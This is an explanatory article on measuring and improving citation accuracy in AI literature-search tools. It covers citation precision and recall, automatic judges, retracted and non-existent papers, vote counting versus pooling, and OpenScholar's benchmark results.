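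Researchers usually score an answer's citations with two measures. Citation recall is the share of claims needing support that get it from their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.

Suppose an answer about caffeine makes ten claims that need support and has 12 citations, because some claims have more than one. The citations support eight of the ten claims, so recall is 8/10, or 0.80. Nine of the 12 citations support their claim, so precision is 9/12, or 0.75. A single score called F1 combines the two:

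F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.80 / (0.75 + 0.80) ≈ 0.77

F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. If an answer makes ten claims and its only citation is accurate, its precision is 1.0 and its recall is 0.1. Their ordinary average is 0.55, but F1 is 0.18.

Asai and colleagues tested OpenScholar with GPT-4o in 2024. Its F1 score was 77.1 out of 100 on yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, but between 37.5 and 51.5 on four sets of questions that required several papers. One good passage can settle a yes-or-no question, whereas a long answer makes many claims that each need support.

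Studies define citation precision differently, so their scores may not be comparable. Asai and colleagues also consider whether a citation is necessary, by checking whether the remaining citations still support the sentence without it. In LongEval, a 2026 competition that included a task on answering scientific questions, the organisers gave each system ten documents per question. They used "citation precision" to mean the share of the documents a system cited that were on their own list of relevant ones.

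Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking scored a perfect 1.0 on that measure. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, Michaels and Johnson (2026) then had another model check the same system's claims against the documents it cited. The cited documents were relevant, but the second model found that they supported only 53% of the claims on average.

An answer with a perfect F1 can still be wrong. If the caffeine trial had a serious flaw, an answer that reported its result accurately would still score 1.0. An answer could also cite only the trials that found a benefit, or omit most of the relevant ones, without lowering its score, because both measures consider only the claims and citations in the answer. A system could even raise its score by making fewer and safer claims.

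### How software checks a citation

Checking a long answer by hand takes hours, so researchers and some developers use software instead. The software splits the answer into claims, fetches the cited text, and uses a language model (the judge) to assess whether the text supports each claim.

The sentence "Caffeine improves older adults' recall in the morning but not in the afternoon" makes two claims, and a paper might support only one. A program that scores the whole sentence has to label it either supported or unsupported, while one that splits it can mark one claim as supported and the other as unsupported.

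The program also has to determine which claims a citation covers. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) uses software that applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. This often matches how people write, but it can also attribute a sentence to a paper that was not cited for it.

The program in *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) extracts the title and any identifiers from the reference and uses them to look up the abstract in databases such as Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. A language model then reads the claim and the abstract and decides whether the abstract supports the claim, contradicts it, or doesn't contain enough information.

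If the model returns either of the first two verdicts, the program stops. Otherwise it looks for the full text, splits it into 5,000-token passages, and uses an embedding search to pick the two closest to the claim. A second model gives the final verdict based on those passages. The program obtained abstracts for 95% of 412 cited papers and full texts for 81%.

Developers can use the same kind of check to correct an answer before anyone sees it, but the gains may be small. Michaels and Johnson built a system that discarded weak passages before writing an answer, then removed citations that didn't support the claims they were attached to. Across 47 questions, the average share of claims supported by the cited documents rose from 74.1% to 75.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The answers also became less relevant to the questions, partly because the system declined to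 answer when the passages it kept didn't contain the answer.

### How well automatic judges agree with people

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature* (Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu) compared language models with human annotators on citations in published medical papers. The tests ran between November 2024 and January 2025, so the models are now old. The best one, Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with the human labels 69% of the time.

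That is less impressive than it sounds. Annotators marked about 61% of the full set of 3,063 labeled citations as accurate. If the test sample had a similar mix, a program that approved every citation without reading anything would have scored about 61%.

Gemini caught 55 of the 220 faulty citations (25%) when it received the whole cited article, but 113 (51%) when a search first picked out the five most relevant sentences. Overall accuracy was 69% both times, so the second method probably also produced more false alarms.

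The human labels were uncertain too. The annotators' agreement on whether a citation was accurate had a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two annotators would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.31 means they agreed about 66% of the time. The annotators were life sciences students who later discussed many of their disagreements and reviewed each other's labels. We can't expect a judge to match the labels much better than people match each other, so part of its apparent error may be noise in the labels.

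More recent automatic checkers have done better, but on easier tests. In Shin and colleagues' study, one found 60 of 62 faulty references and wrongly flagged about three of the 208 sound ones. Most of the faults were identifiers that led to the wrong article, which a program can detect by comparing two titles. It takes more judgement to decide whether a claim such as "prevents memory loss" overstates a trial's findings.

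Sadeghi and colleagues' program agreed with the human labels on 86.7% of the claims in a test set of 91. The best single model with only abstracts scored 82.2%, a difference of about four claims. GPT-3.5 wrote the contradicted claims by negating real sentences from papers, and such claims are much easier to spot than ones that overstate a finding or leave out a condition.

Judges also differ in how readily they approve a citation. Sadeghi and colleagues tested several models on 565 claims, giving them only the abstracts. GPT-5.4 classified 62% of the supported claims as supported and most of the rest as having too little information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 81% of them as supported, but it also approved 34% of the claims for which the abstract contained too little information.

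These differences can change a study's main result. If 80 of 100 citations support their claims and the other 20 don't contain enough information, then at the rates above GPT-5.4 would flag at least 46 as faulty and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 28, when the true number is 20. A published misattribution rate therefore partly reflects the judge's errors, unless the researchers have measured and corrected for them.

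### Checking against an abstract only

Checking against the abstract alone can flag correct citations as wrong. For example, a judge that reads only the abstract of the invented tea trial will reject a correct citation of the memory result in the paper's table. Such errors are probably common with detailed claims, since about a fifth of the cited abstracts in the amoeba test lacked the evidence.

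The judge can also make the opposite mistake. If the caffeine trial's abstract reports only that "caffeine improved recall in older adults", the judge will approve an answer that repeats this. It would need the results section to detect that the improvement occurred only in the morning.

Sadeghi and colleagues measured how much full text helped. The table gives each model's percentage of correct verdicts on their test set with only the abstract, and with the full text available if the abstract wasn't enough.

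| Judge | Abstract only | With full text as a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.2 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 | 79.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.4 | 75.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.4 for abstracts, then GPT-4 for full text | | 86.7 |

Full text helped the cautious GPT-5.4 most and made little difference to the others. The test set is so small that only the larger differences are meaningful. The test may also understate the value of full text, because the human labels seem to be based on what each abstract shows. If a judge found support in the body of a paper whose abstract had too little information, the test would count its verdict as wrong.

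Abstract-only checking can also distort comparisons between systems. Asai and colleagues checked OpenScholar's citations against the passages it had retrieved, which could come from anywhere in a paper. Unaided models supplied only paper titles, so the team checked their citations against abstracts. The checking method may therefore partly explain the unaided models' low citation scores, although most of the papers they named didn't exist.

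### How often AI answers misattribute

The best-known study of this problem in medicine is SourceCheckup, which Wu and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. They built a tool that automatically checks whether the sources a model cites support its medical statements, and used it to test seven models. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* reports that between 50% and 90% of the models' responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

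The two results are closer than they look, because one unsupported statement keeps a whole response from being fully supported. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, a response with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

In their work on LongEval, Michaels and Johnson compared each answer's claims with all ten documents the system had received, and then with only the documents it cited. For GPT-5.5 Thinking, the ten documents supported 56% of the claims on average, and the cited ones supported 42%. So about 14% of the claims were supported only by documents the answer didn't cite, and 44% had no support in any of the ten.

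They conclude that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote much of their answers from memory. This is plausible, since the corresponding figures for a smaller model that received selected passages were both 74%. But the two larger models received whole documents, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only judge of every answer, with no check against human verdicts. Some of the claims it rejected may have been reasonable summaries of long texts, and claims written from memory may still be true.

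Onweller and colleagues studied research reports based on web pages instead of papers. They gave 130 questions to 14 models and checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts. For the 11 leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of checks. A reader who clicks a link and skims the page would miss most of these failures.

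The facts became less reliable as the models searched more. With at most two tool calls, GPT-5.4 passed 79% of the fact checks, but with up to 150 calls it passed 17%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have too many sources. Their rule for assigning citations may also lower the scores if longer reports contain more uncited sentences before each citation. The extra searching that helps an agent find more studies may make it report them less accurately.

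### How often human authors misquote

Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies of quotation errors in the medical literature, covering 32,074 quotations. In this field, a quotation is any statement that an author attributes to a source, whether or not it uses the source's exact words. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%).

An estimated 8.0% of quotations contain major errors, which seriously misrepresent the source, and 7.8% contain minor errors. In one minor error, an author wrote of "42 patients" when the original paper had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. An estimated 5.3% of quotations credit a finding to a paper that only cites it. These estimates come from different sets of studies, so they don't add up exactly to the total. The error rate has stayed about the same since research on it began in the 1980s.

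The table sets this rate beside the studies of AI systems.

| Study | Text checked | What counted as a fault | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SourceCheckup | Medical answers by GPT-4o with web search | Statement that its sources don't support | About 30% of statements |
| Shin and colleagues | Cardiology reviews by three models | Faulty reference, mostly a wrong identifier | 11.5% (GPT-5.5) to 29.6% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) of references |
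| Jeong | Biomedical answers by AI agents | Real paper that doesn't support the claim | 15.9% of working citations by one AI judge, 10.6% by another |
| Onweller and colleagues | Web-based reports by 11 leading models | Fact that the page contradicts, omits or leaves uncertain | 23% to 61% of checks |
| Michaels and Johnson | Science answers by two leading models | Claim that the cited documents don't support | 47% and 58% of claims |
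| Baethge and Jergas | Medical papers by human authors | Any quotation error | 16.9% of quotations |

Jeong's result is the most comparable to the human one, because both are shares of citations in biomedical text. A paper that doesn't support the claim at all would usually count as a major error, so the agents' 10.6% or 15.9% can be compared with 8.0% for human authors. This suggests the agents are somewhat worse, though Jeong hasn't yet compared the AI judges with human experts.

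The percentages for statements and claims are harder to compare with the human rate. They count claims without adequate support, so they resemble citation recall, whereas the human studies resemble citation precision because they check only the citations that authors included. Baethge and Jergas note that none of the studies counted places where an author should have cited something and didn't.

Error rates also depend on how strictly annotators judge citations. Sarol and colleagues found errors in 39% of citations to 100 highly cited biomedical papers, more than twice Baethge and Jergas's average, although humans wrote the citations in both studies. Sarol's annotators also counted citations as errors when it was unclear what the author was citing. A fair comparison of human and AI citations would mix them, hide which were which, and have the same experts judge them all.

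Human errors also get into AI answers. If a review article misreports the caffeine trial, a RAG system that retrieves the review can quote it accurately and still repeat the mistake. The citation would then pass an automatic check against the review.

### Checking one sentence by hand

Few readers will check every citation in a long answer, so it makes sense to start with the sentences that a decision depends on, especially those with a number, a comparison or a causal claim. Suppose an answer says "Caffeine improves short-term memory in older adults by 12%" and cites the invented caffeine trial.

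1. Open the link and compare the title and authors with those in the answer. If they don't match, search for the title, because the identifier may be the only mistake. Here they match.
2. List what the sentence asserts. This one says that caffeine caused an improvement, that the people were older adults, that the outcome was short-term memory, and that the size was 12%.
3. Search the paper for the most specific detail. "12%" appears only in the introduction, next to a reference to the earlier study of students, so the trial didn't produce that number.
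4. Read the paper's own results, including the tables, and the description of who took part. The caffeine group recalled 7.4 words and the placebo group 7.0, a difference of about 6%, and only in the morning.
5. Correct the sentence, or delete it if nothing in the paper supports it. A correct version would be "In one trial of 120 people over 65, caffeine slightly improved recall of a word list in the morning but not in the afternoon."

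If only the abstract is available, the reader can check the main finding but should treat any number or conditions in the sentence as unverified. When a sentence cites two papers for a single finding, at least one of them should report the whole finding. If each paper reports only half, the model may have combined separate findings into one.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds the question of whether the source is adequate for the intended use. The corrected sentence is accurate, but a difference of 0.4 words after one tablet is a poor reason for a 70-year-old to start drinking more coffee.

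## Handling retracted, non-existent and conflicting studies

An answer can report its sources accurately and still be wrong. Suppose it says that caffeine improves recall in older adults and cites a trial that found this. The journal may since have retracted the paper because the authors made up the data. Five better trials may have found something else, or researchers may have run several trials that found no benefit and never published them. If the source is a review, some of the studies it lists may not exist. A citation check would miss all four problems because it compares the sentence only with the cited text.

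### How a retraction reaches a search tool

When a journal retracts a paper, it usually leaves the paper online, marks it as retracted and publishes a separate notice. The publisher should also register the retraction with Crossref, so that software can look it up by DOI. Publishers don't always do this, so staff at Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions, collect notices from PubMed and publishers' websites and check each one by hand. Crossref acquired their database in 2023 and later added it to its own records. According to Crossref, the database contains more retractions than publishers had registered. OpenAlex and other databases copy the information from Crossref, and search tools copy it from those databases.

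These copies often disagree. Schneider, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science. Of the publications that at least one source listed as retracted, 10,512 (21%) appeared in another source without the retraction. Scopus lacked the label for 32% of the listed publications it held, and Web of Science for 4%. Some of the disagreement involved retraction notices. When the team checked 201 listed items by hand, 59 were notices rather than retracted papers.

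Databases can also label sound papers as retracted. OpenAlex records retraction in a single true-or-false field, and for three months it marked papers as retracted when they had received only a correction or an expression of concern. *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* (Hauschke and Nazarovets, 2024) reports that this affected about 2,300 records, including the paper that introduced a widely used PCR test for COVID-19. OpenAlex corrected the records in March 2024, but two of its downloadable copies still contain the error. A tool that uses one of those copies to filter out retracted papers would wrongly exclude the PCR paper.

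OpenAlex now seems to label older retractions well. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked up 397 retracted papers in October 2026 and found that OpenAlex had labelled 392 of them. All had been retracted for at least two years, so the result doesn't show how quickly OpenAlex labels new retractions.

### Why a stored copy can miss a retraction

Many tools search their own stored copies of papers, which don't change when a journal retracts a paper. In *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, librarians at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, describe searching three tools for a breast cancer paper that its journal had retracted in May 2025. SciSpace offered the original PDF with no retraction mark. When the librarians asked its chatbot whether the paper had been retracted, it replied that the paper didn't discuss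 this.

Gracia found the same problem on a larger scale in the second version of peS2o, the collection that OpenScholar used in its 2024 tests. He searched it for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, and estimates that it holds about 12,200 of them. For 79% of a sample of 145 of these papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. The collection runs to January 2023, so its developers could have used the retraction notices. An AI model did the reading for this study, with little human checking.

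Not all of these papers have false findings. The most common reasons for retraction were errors or unreliable results (27%) and paper mills or manipulated peer review (22%). Paper mills are businesses that sell fake papers or authorship. Another 10% involved duplicate publication, where the finding may be correct but a system could count it twice.

### Tests of research tools

MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a June 2025 test in which reporters asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. All four tools cited some of the papers, and none mentioned a retraction.

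Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They took 15 retracted papers, ten of them among the most cited of all retracted papers, and asked each tool for an overview of each paper's topic and for relevant articles. The table shows how many papers each tool presented without a warning.

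| Tool | MIT Technology Review (of 21) | Labenbacher and colleagues (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 18 | 6 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 17 | |
| Perplexity | 11 | 6 |
| Elicit | 5 | |
| SciSpace | | 8 |
| ScienceOS | | 6 |
| Claude | | 6 |
| ChatGPT 5 | | 3 |
| Gemini | | 3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | | 2 |

The first column is closer to a worst case, because the questions came from the retracted papers. The second column resembles ordinary use, but a tool could do well there just by not finding the paper. The same caveat applies to *AI misuse of retracted literature*, which asked questions based on 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT based 74 answers on retracted work and DeepSeek based one, but ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind each question.

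Labenbacher and colleagues also asked each tool to summarise the paper, say whether it had been retracted, and explain why. ChatGPT 5 answered all five questions correctly for eight of the 15 papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus didn't do so for any paper. A tool that answers only from the text of papers is unlikely to get the last two questions right, whereas a general assistant can find news coverage.

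News coverage helps most with famous cases. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay compared a much-discussed retraction with one that had attracted a single Retraction Watch post. Ai2's ScholarQA mentioned the first retraction but not the second, probably because other papers had discussed only the first. Undermind did the reverse, and only its record for the second paper had "RETRACTED" in the title. Other tools labelled a paper as retracted in the search results but used it in the written answer without a warning.

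These tests are more than a year old, and the tools have changed since, but the problem still occurs. In October 2026, McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste (*When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, 2026). ChatGPT recommended a paper that its journal had retracted in 2017 and didn't mention the retraction.

### Checking for retractions

Developers can't rely on a language model's memory to identify retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted papers. The models wrongly classified the paper as not retracted in 82% to 88% of cases.

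Better retraction data makes a large difference. After the MIT Technology Review test, Consensus added data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources. When the reporters repeated the test in August 2025, Consensus cited five of the 21 papers, down from 18.

A system can either exclude retracted papers or label them clearly for the model. Excluding them is simpler and suits most questions, but a label is better when someone asks about the retracted paper itself. Gracia's study provides some indirect evidence that models use such labels. He showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages of European Union law and asked which version applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, close to chance. With labels giving the date and identifying the correction, the four larger models chose it at least 99% of the time.

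The check should run when the system writes the answer, because a journal may have retracted a paper since the developers last updated the collection. Crossref publishes a new copy of the Retraction Watch data every working day, so this takes little effort. Uploaded files need the same check. Tay found that chatbots summarised a retracted paper without a warning even when the PDF had "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages. He suggests that software extract the DOI from the file and look it up.

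Removing a retracted paper doesn't remove its influence on other papers. In *Retracted, but still cited*, Thornhill (2026) counted 323,756 citations made after the cited paper's retraction, about a third of all dated citations to retracted papers. Some of the citing papers only mention the retracted study, while others rely on it. A meta-analysis that included a fabricated trial may report a wrong average, and checking whether the meta-analysis itself was retracted won't reveal this. A careful system would also check for retractions among the studies that a review includes.

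Many unreliable papers are never retracted, or are retracted only after years. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to one suspected paper mill. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite these papers.

### The audit of 111 million references

Published papers can also cite studies that don't exist. Khalpey, King and Abraham (2026) accept in *Retraction* that 25 of the 35 studies in their systematic review of small language models in healthcare match no identifiable source. The review's tables labelled them "[Placeholder]". The journal retracted the review in September 2026, although its authors wanted to correct it. Before then, a RAG system could have accurately quoted the review's claim to cover 35 studies.

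Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated how common invented references have become. They extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated 2020 to 2025. The papers came from arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv, the social science server SSRN, and a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central. They checked the references in four steps:

1. Software searched for each title in records from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It matched 95.1% of the references.
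2. A language model removed references to things other than academic works, such as news articles. This left 2.33% of references unmatched.
3. Software extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. This left 1.54%.
4. The team looked up the rest in Google Scholar. They accepted a title if it had a clear match or if several papers cited it.

A reference with no database match may still be real, because software can misread a title and databases have gaps. The team's baseline was therefore the share of references with no match before language models came into wide use. If 1.0% of references had no match in 2022 and 1.4% had none in 2025, the team would attribute the extra 0.4 percentage points to hallucination. This method estimates how many references are invented but can't identify which ones.

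The unmatched rate was stable until late 2022 and then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. These are the estimates for August 2025:

| Source | Share of references invented | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues extended the trend to December and estimated 146,932 invented references in the four sources for 2025. Something other than language models could have raised the unmatched rate after 2022, but fields and papers with more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references. The true number may be higher because the fourth step accepts a title that several papers cite, which could let through an invented reference that enough authors copied.

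Moderation and journal review removed few invented references. An estimated 79% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. Of those in bioRxiv preprints that journals later published, 85% remained in the published version. Most affected papers contained only a few, so one invented reference doesn't mean the whole paper is fake.

Some invented references have entered bibliographic databases as records. Google Scholar creates entries for works it finds only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these that match no real publication. A system that checks only whether a title appears in Google Scholar could accept a paper that doesn't exist. Zhao and colleagues treated records in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex as real, so their audit can't show whether those databases have the same problem.

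A safer check requires a DOI that leads to the right title on the publisher's site, or an abstract or full text that the system can read. But some real older papers and reports have neither, so a person should check those by hand. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* tested agreement between models as a filter for references that models write from memory. When at least three models gave the same reference, it was accurate 95.6% of the time. The filter probably favours well-known papers, since several models are unlikely to recall the same obscure one.

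The trend may have reversed since the data ended. A headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) in late November suggested that hallucinated references may be a thing of the past, and the newer agents in Jeong's test also produced very few. But the hallucinated references already in published papers will remain unless someone corrects them.

### Finding studies that disagree

A search for "caffeine improves memory" tends to return papers reporting that it does, so a system may need to search deliberately for disagreement. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* describes ContraCrow, a version of PaperQA2 built to do this. A language model lists the claims in a paper. PaperQA2 then searches the literature for evidence against each claim and rates the result on an 11-point scale from agreement to contradiction.

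The developers ran the system on 93 randomly chosen biology papers. It extracted about 35 claims per paper and flagged an average of 2.34 as contradicted by other work. Biologists who checked these findings agreed with 70%, which leaves about 1.6 contradictions per paper, or one claim in 21. The 70% measures only precision. The number of contradictions the system missed is unknown because nobody had a full list of them.

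In *Reading Between the Citations*, Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran (2026) describe a system that uses what later papers say about a study to label each citation as critique, adoption, benchmark or neutral. It can then list all the critiques of a given paper. They built it for 127 computer vision papers, and its labels agreed well with a person's on a sample of 150. But many citations may adopt a paper's method while a single one shows that the method doesn't work, so users need to read the critiques as well as count them.

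A system that finds a disagreement needs to work out the reason. Two caffeine trials may differ because one tested people in the morning and the other in the afternoon, or because one gave a larger dose. In other cases, the measurements may be compatible even though one paper reports that "caffeine improved recall" and another that "caffeine had no significant effect".

### Why counting papers misleads

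Some tools summarise conflicting studies by counting the papers on each side. Consensus, for example, has offered a meter that shows how many papers support a yes or no answer to a question. Statisticians call this vote counting, and it can give the wrong answer even when every study is sound.

The reason is statistical power, the chance that a study will get a statistically significant result if the effect is real. Small studies often have low power. If caffeine does improve memory and each of six trials has 40% power, then on average only 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 of them will reach significance. There is a 54% chance that two or fewer will and only an 18% chance that four or more will, so a majority vote usually won't detect the benefit.

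More studies make the problem worse. With 60 such trials, 24 would be significant on average, and the chance that more than half are significant falls to about 4%.

Pooling uses the size of each result instead of a yes or no. Suppose six equally sized trials measured how many more words people recalled after caffeine than after a placebo. Each trial has a standard error of 0.3 words, a measure of how much its result could vary by chance. A result is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.59 words, from zero.

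| Trial | Extra words recalled | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Yes |
| B | 0.7 | Yes |
| C | 0.5 | No |
| D | 0.4 | No |
| E | 0.3 | No |
| F | 0.2 | No |

A vote comes out four to two against caffeine, although all six trials found some improvement. The average improvement is 0.5 words. Pooling the six trials reduces the standard error to 0.3 / √6, or about 0.12, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.74 words and excludes zero. Six trials with 40% power each have about 99% power when pooled.

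Even trials A and F don't contradict each other, because their difference of 0.7 words could easily be due to chance in trials this small.

When combining trials of different sizes, reviewers usually weight each one by 1 divided by its squared standard error, so a trial with half the standard error counts four times as much. To do the same, a system needs the numbers from each paper, which are often in tables it can't read reliably. The studies must also measure similar things. If caffeine helps in the morning but not in the afternoon, a single average would be wrong for both times of day.

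### Weak studies

Pooling studies reduces chance error but not bias. Suppose that healthier retirees have better memory and also drink more coffee. Twenty large surveys would show better memory among coffee drinkers even if coffee does nothing, and pooling them would give a precise but wrong estimate. A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides who gets the coffee.

A system can filter studies by their design, as *Medea* does when it scores the type of each study. But a label such as "randomised trial" doesn't show whether the trial was done well. Reviewers also check how the researchers assigned people to groups, whether participants knew what they were taking, and how many dropped out. They then often repeat the analysis without the weakest studies. If the result changes, the system should report that in its answer.

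There is some evidence that asking a language model to rate a paper is not enough to identify unreliable research. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns*, Thelwall (2025) had GPT-4o mini assess 217 studies that journals had retracted or critics had questioned. It gave 190 of them relatively high scores, and none of its 6,510 reports mentioned the problems. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and a current one may do better. But a paper with fabricated data can describe an excellent method, so even a good reviewer may not detect the fraud from the text.

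### Studies that nobody published

Researchers and journals are more likely to publish positive results than null results, which show no effect. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a study of survey experiments in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published, and 60 points more likely to be written up. A search of published papers cannot find studies that researchers never wrote up.

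In the caffeine example, suppose only trials A and B were published in a journal. A perfect search would find both and the citations would be accurate, but the pooled estimate would be 0.8 words instead of 0.5. Pooling can't correct this because it includes only the trials the system has.

Chauhan measures the distortion as the share of published hypotheses that papers present as successful, minus the share that are true or replicate. In psychology, a large project repeated 100 studies and about 36% replicated. If papers present 92% of hypotheses as successful, the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. This figure is rough because the 92% is an assumption and a replication can miss a real effect for the same reason a small trial can.

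Chauhan also argues that AI systems widen the gap, because a query based on a hypothesis resembles abstracts that support that hypothesis. Authors also tend to leave negative findings out of titles and abstracts. Searching full texts should recover some of these findings, but not those that were never written up.

The best way to find unpublished trials is to search trial registries. If a registry lists six caffeine trials and the search finds papers for only two, the system can report that four are missing. Some registries also include results, which a reviewer can pool with the published ones. Searching registries works well for medical trials but less well in fields where few researchers register their studies.

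Reviewers can also check whether small studies report larger effects than large ones. A small study needs a large effect to reach significance, so this pattern suggests that small studies with weaker results are missing. But small trials may differ for other reasons, such as treating sicker patients, and with only six studies the pattern could easily be chance.

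## Testing whether retrieval improves the answers

The fairest way to find out whether retrieval helps is to give the same model the same questions twice, once with a search of the literature and once without, and grade both sets of answers the same way. Many published comparisons change more than the search. If a search tool built on one model beats a chatbot built on another, the difference could come from the search, the model or the instructions.

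Asai and colleagues ran the fair comparison in 2024 with three models, using ScholarQABench, a set of tests that they built alongside OpenScholar.

### What ScholarQABench contains

ScholarQABench combines three older sets of questions, which a single paper can answer, with four new sets that usually need several papers.

| Set | Field | Questions | What the tests grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Biomedicine | 208 | True-or-false accuracy, citations |
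| PubMedQA | Biomedicine | 843 | Yes-or-no accuracy, citations |
| QASA | Computer science | 1,375 | Word overlap with a reference answer, citations |
| ScholarQA-CS | Computer science | 100 | Points that experts listed, citations |
| ScholarQA-Bio | Biomedicine | 1,451 | Citations only |
| ScholarQA-Neuro | Neuroscience | 1,308 | Citations only |
| ScholarQA-Multi | Computer science, physics, biomedicine | 108 | Ratings by a model and by experts, citations |

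The four new sets have 2,967 questions, but experts wrote 2,759 of these (93%) without answers because their time was expensive. For those questions, the tests can check whether the citations in a response support its text, but not whether the response is right. The correctness scores for literature questions come from only 100 questions, all in computer science.

For each of those 100 questions, two experts searched the web and listed the points a good answer should contain, 4.4 on average, with supporting quotes. A version of GPT-4o then graded the answers. The listed points make up 60% of the score, and general qualities, including length, expertise, citations and quoted excerpts, make up the other 40%.

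If the caffeine question were graded this way, the list might have four points: the size of the effect, the dose, the time of day and the participants' ages. An answer that covered three of them and got 80% for general qualities would score 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 80 = 77.

### GPT-4o with and without retrieval

In the table, plain retrieval means one search of OpenScholar's collection and one draft. The last column adds the rest of OpenScholar's pipeline, including reranking and feedback.

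| Test | Unaided | Plain retrieval | OpenScholar's pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS, correctness (of 100) | 45.0 | 52.4 | 57.7 |
| PubMedQA, accuracy (%) | 65.8 | 75.1 | 74.8 |
| SciFact, accuracy (%) | 77.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| QASA, word overlap (of 100) | 21.2 | 18.3 | 18.7 |
| ScholarQA-Multi, model's rating (of 5) | 4.01 | 4.03 | 4.51 |
| Cost per computer science question | $0.006 | $0.01 | $0.05 |

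On the computer science questions, plain retrieval added 7.4 points and the rest of the pipeline added another 5.3. Plain retrieval also raised the scores of two Llama models on these questions, by 4.8 points for the small one and 3.6 for the large one.

The improvement in content may be smaller than 7.4 points, because the score also counts general qualities, including citations and excerpts, which an unaided model can't supply reliably. If the unaided answers covered the listed points equally well but scored 18.5 points lower on general qualities, the overall gap would still be 7.4 points (0.4 × 18.5).

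QASA is the exception, since GPT-4o's score fell from 21.2 to 18.3 with plain retrieval. One possible reason is that the system had to search the whole collection and may have retrieved passages from the wrong papers. But both Llama models improved on the same questions, the larger one from 13.7 to 22.7.

The scoring method could also be responsible. QASA answers get a ROUGE-L score, which measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. Suppose the reference is "caffeine improved recall in the morning". The answer "caffeine improved recall in the afternoon" is wrong but scores 0.83, because it matches five of the six words. "People remembered more words before noon" is right but scores zero, because it shares no words with the reference. GPT-4o's three-point drop and the Llama models' gains on this measure are therefore weak evidence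 that retrieval changed the quality of their answers.

OpenScholar's best-known result isn't a same-model comparison. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), a press release on the version published in *Nature*, reports that OpenScholar beat GPT-4o by 6.1% in correctness and PaperQA2 by 5.5%. These figures match the detailed results in the 2024 preprint, where OpenScholar's small model scored 51.1, GPT-4o 45.0 and PaperQA2 45.6. (The preprint's own summary gives the leads as 5% and 7%.)

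But GPT-4o had no search in that comparison. When it could search the same collection, it scored 52.4, slightly ahead of the small model. So a small model with specialised training and a good pipeline came close to a much larger one with plain retrieval, at about a third of the cost.

### Why OpenScholar's rate of fabricated citations is zero

Retrieval made a much larger difference to fabricated citations. Asai and colleagues looked up every paper the models cited and counted those that didn't exist.

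| Model | Computer science: papers cited per answer | Computer science: invented | Biomedicine: papers cited per answer | Biomedicine: invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unaided | 5.7 | 79% | 5.2 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, unaided | 6.1 | 78% | 7.0 | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unaided | 5.2 | 92% | 5.6 | 98% |
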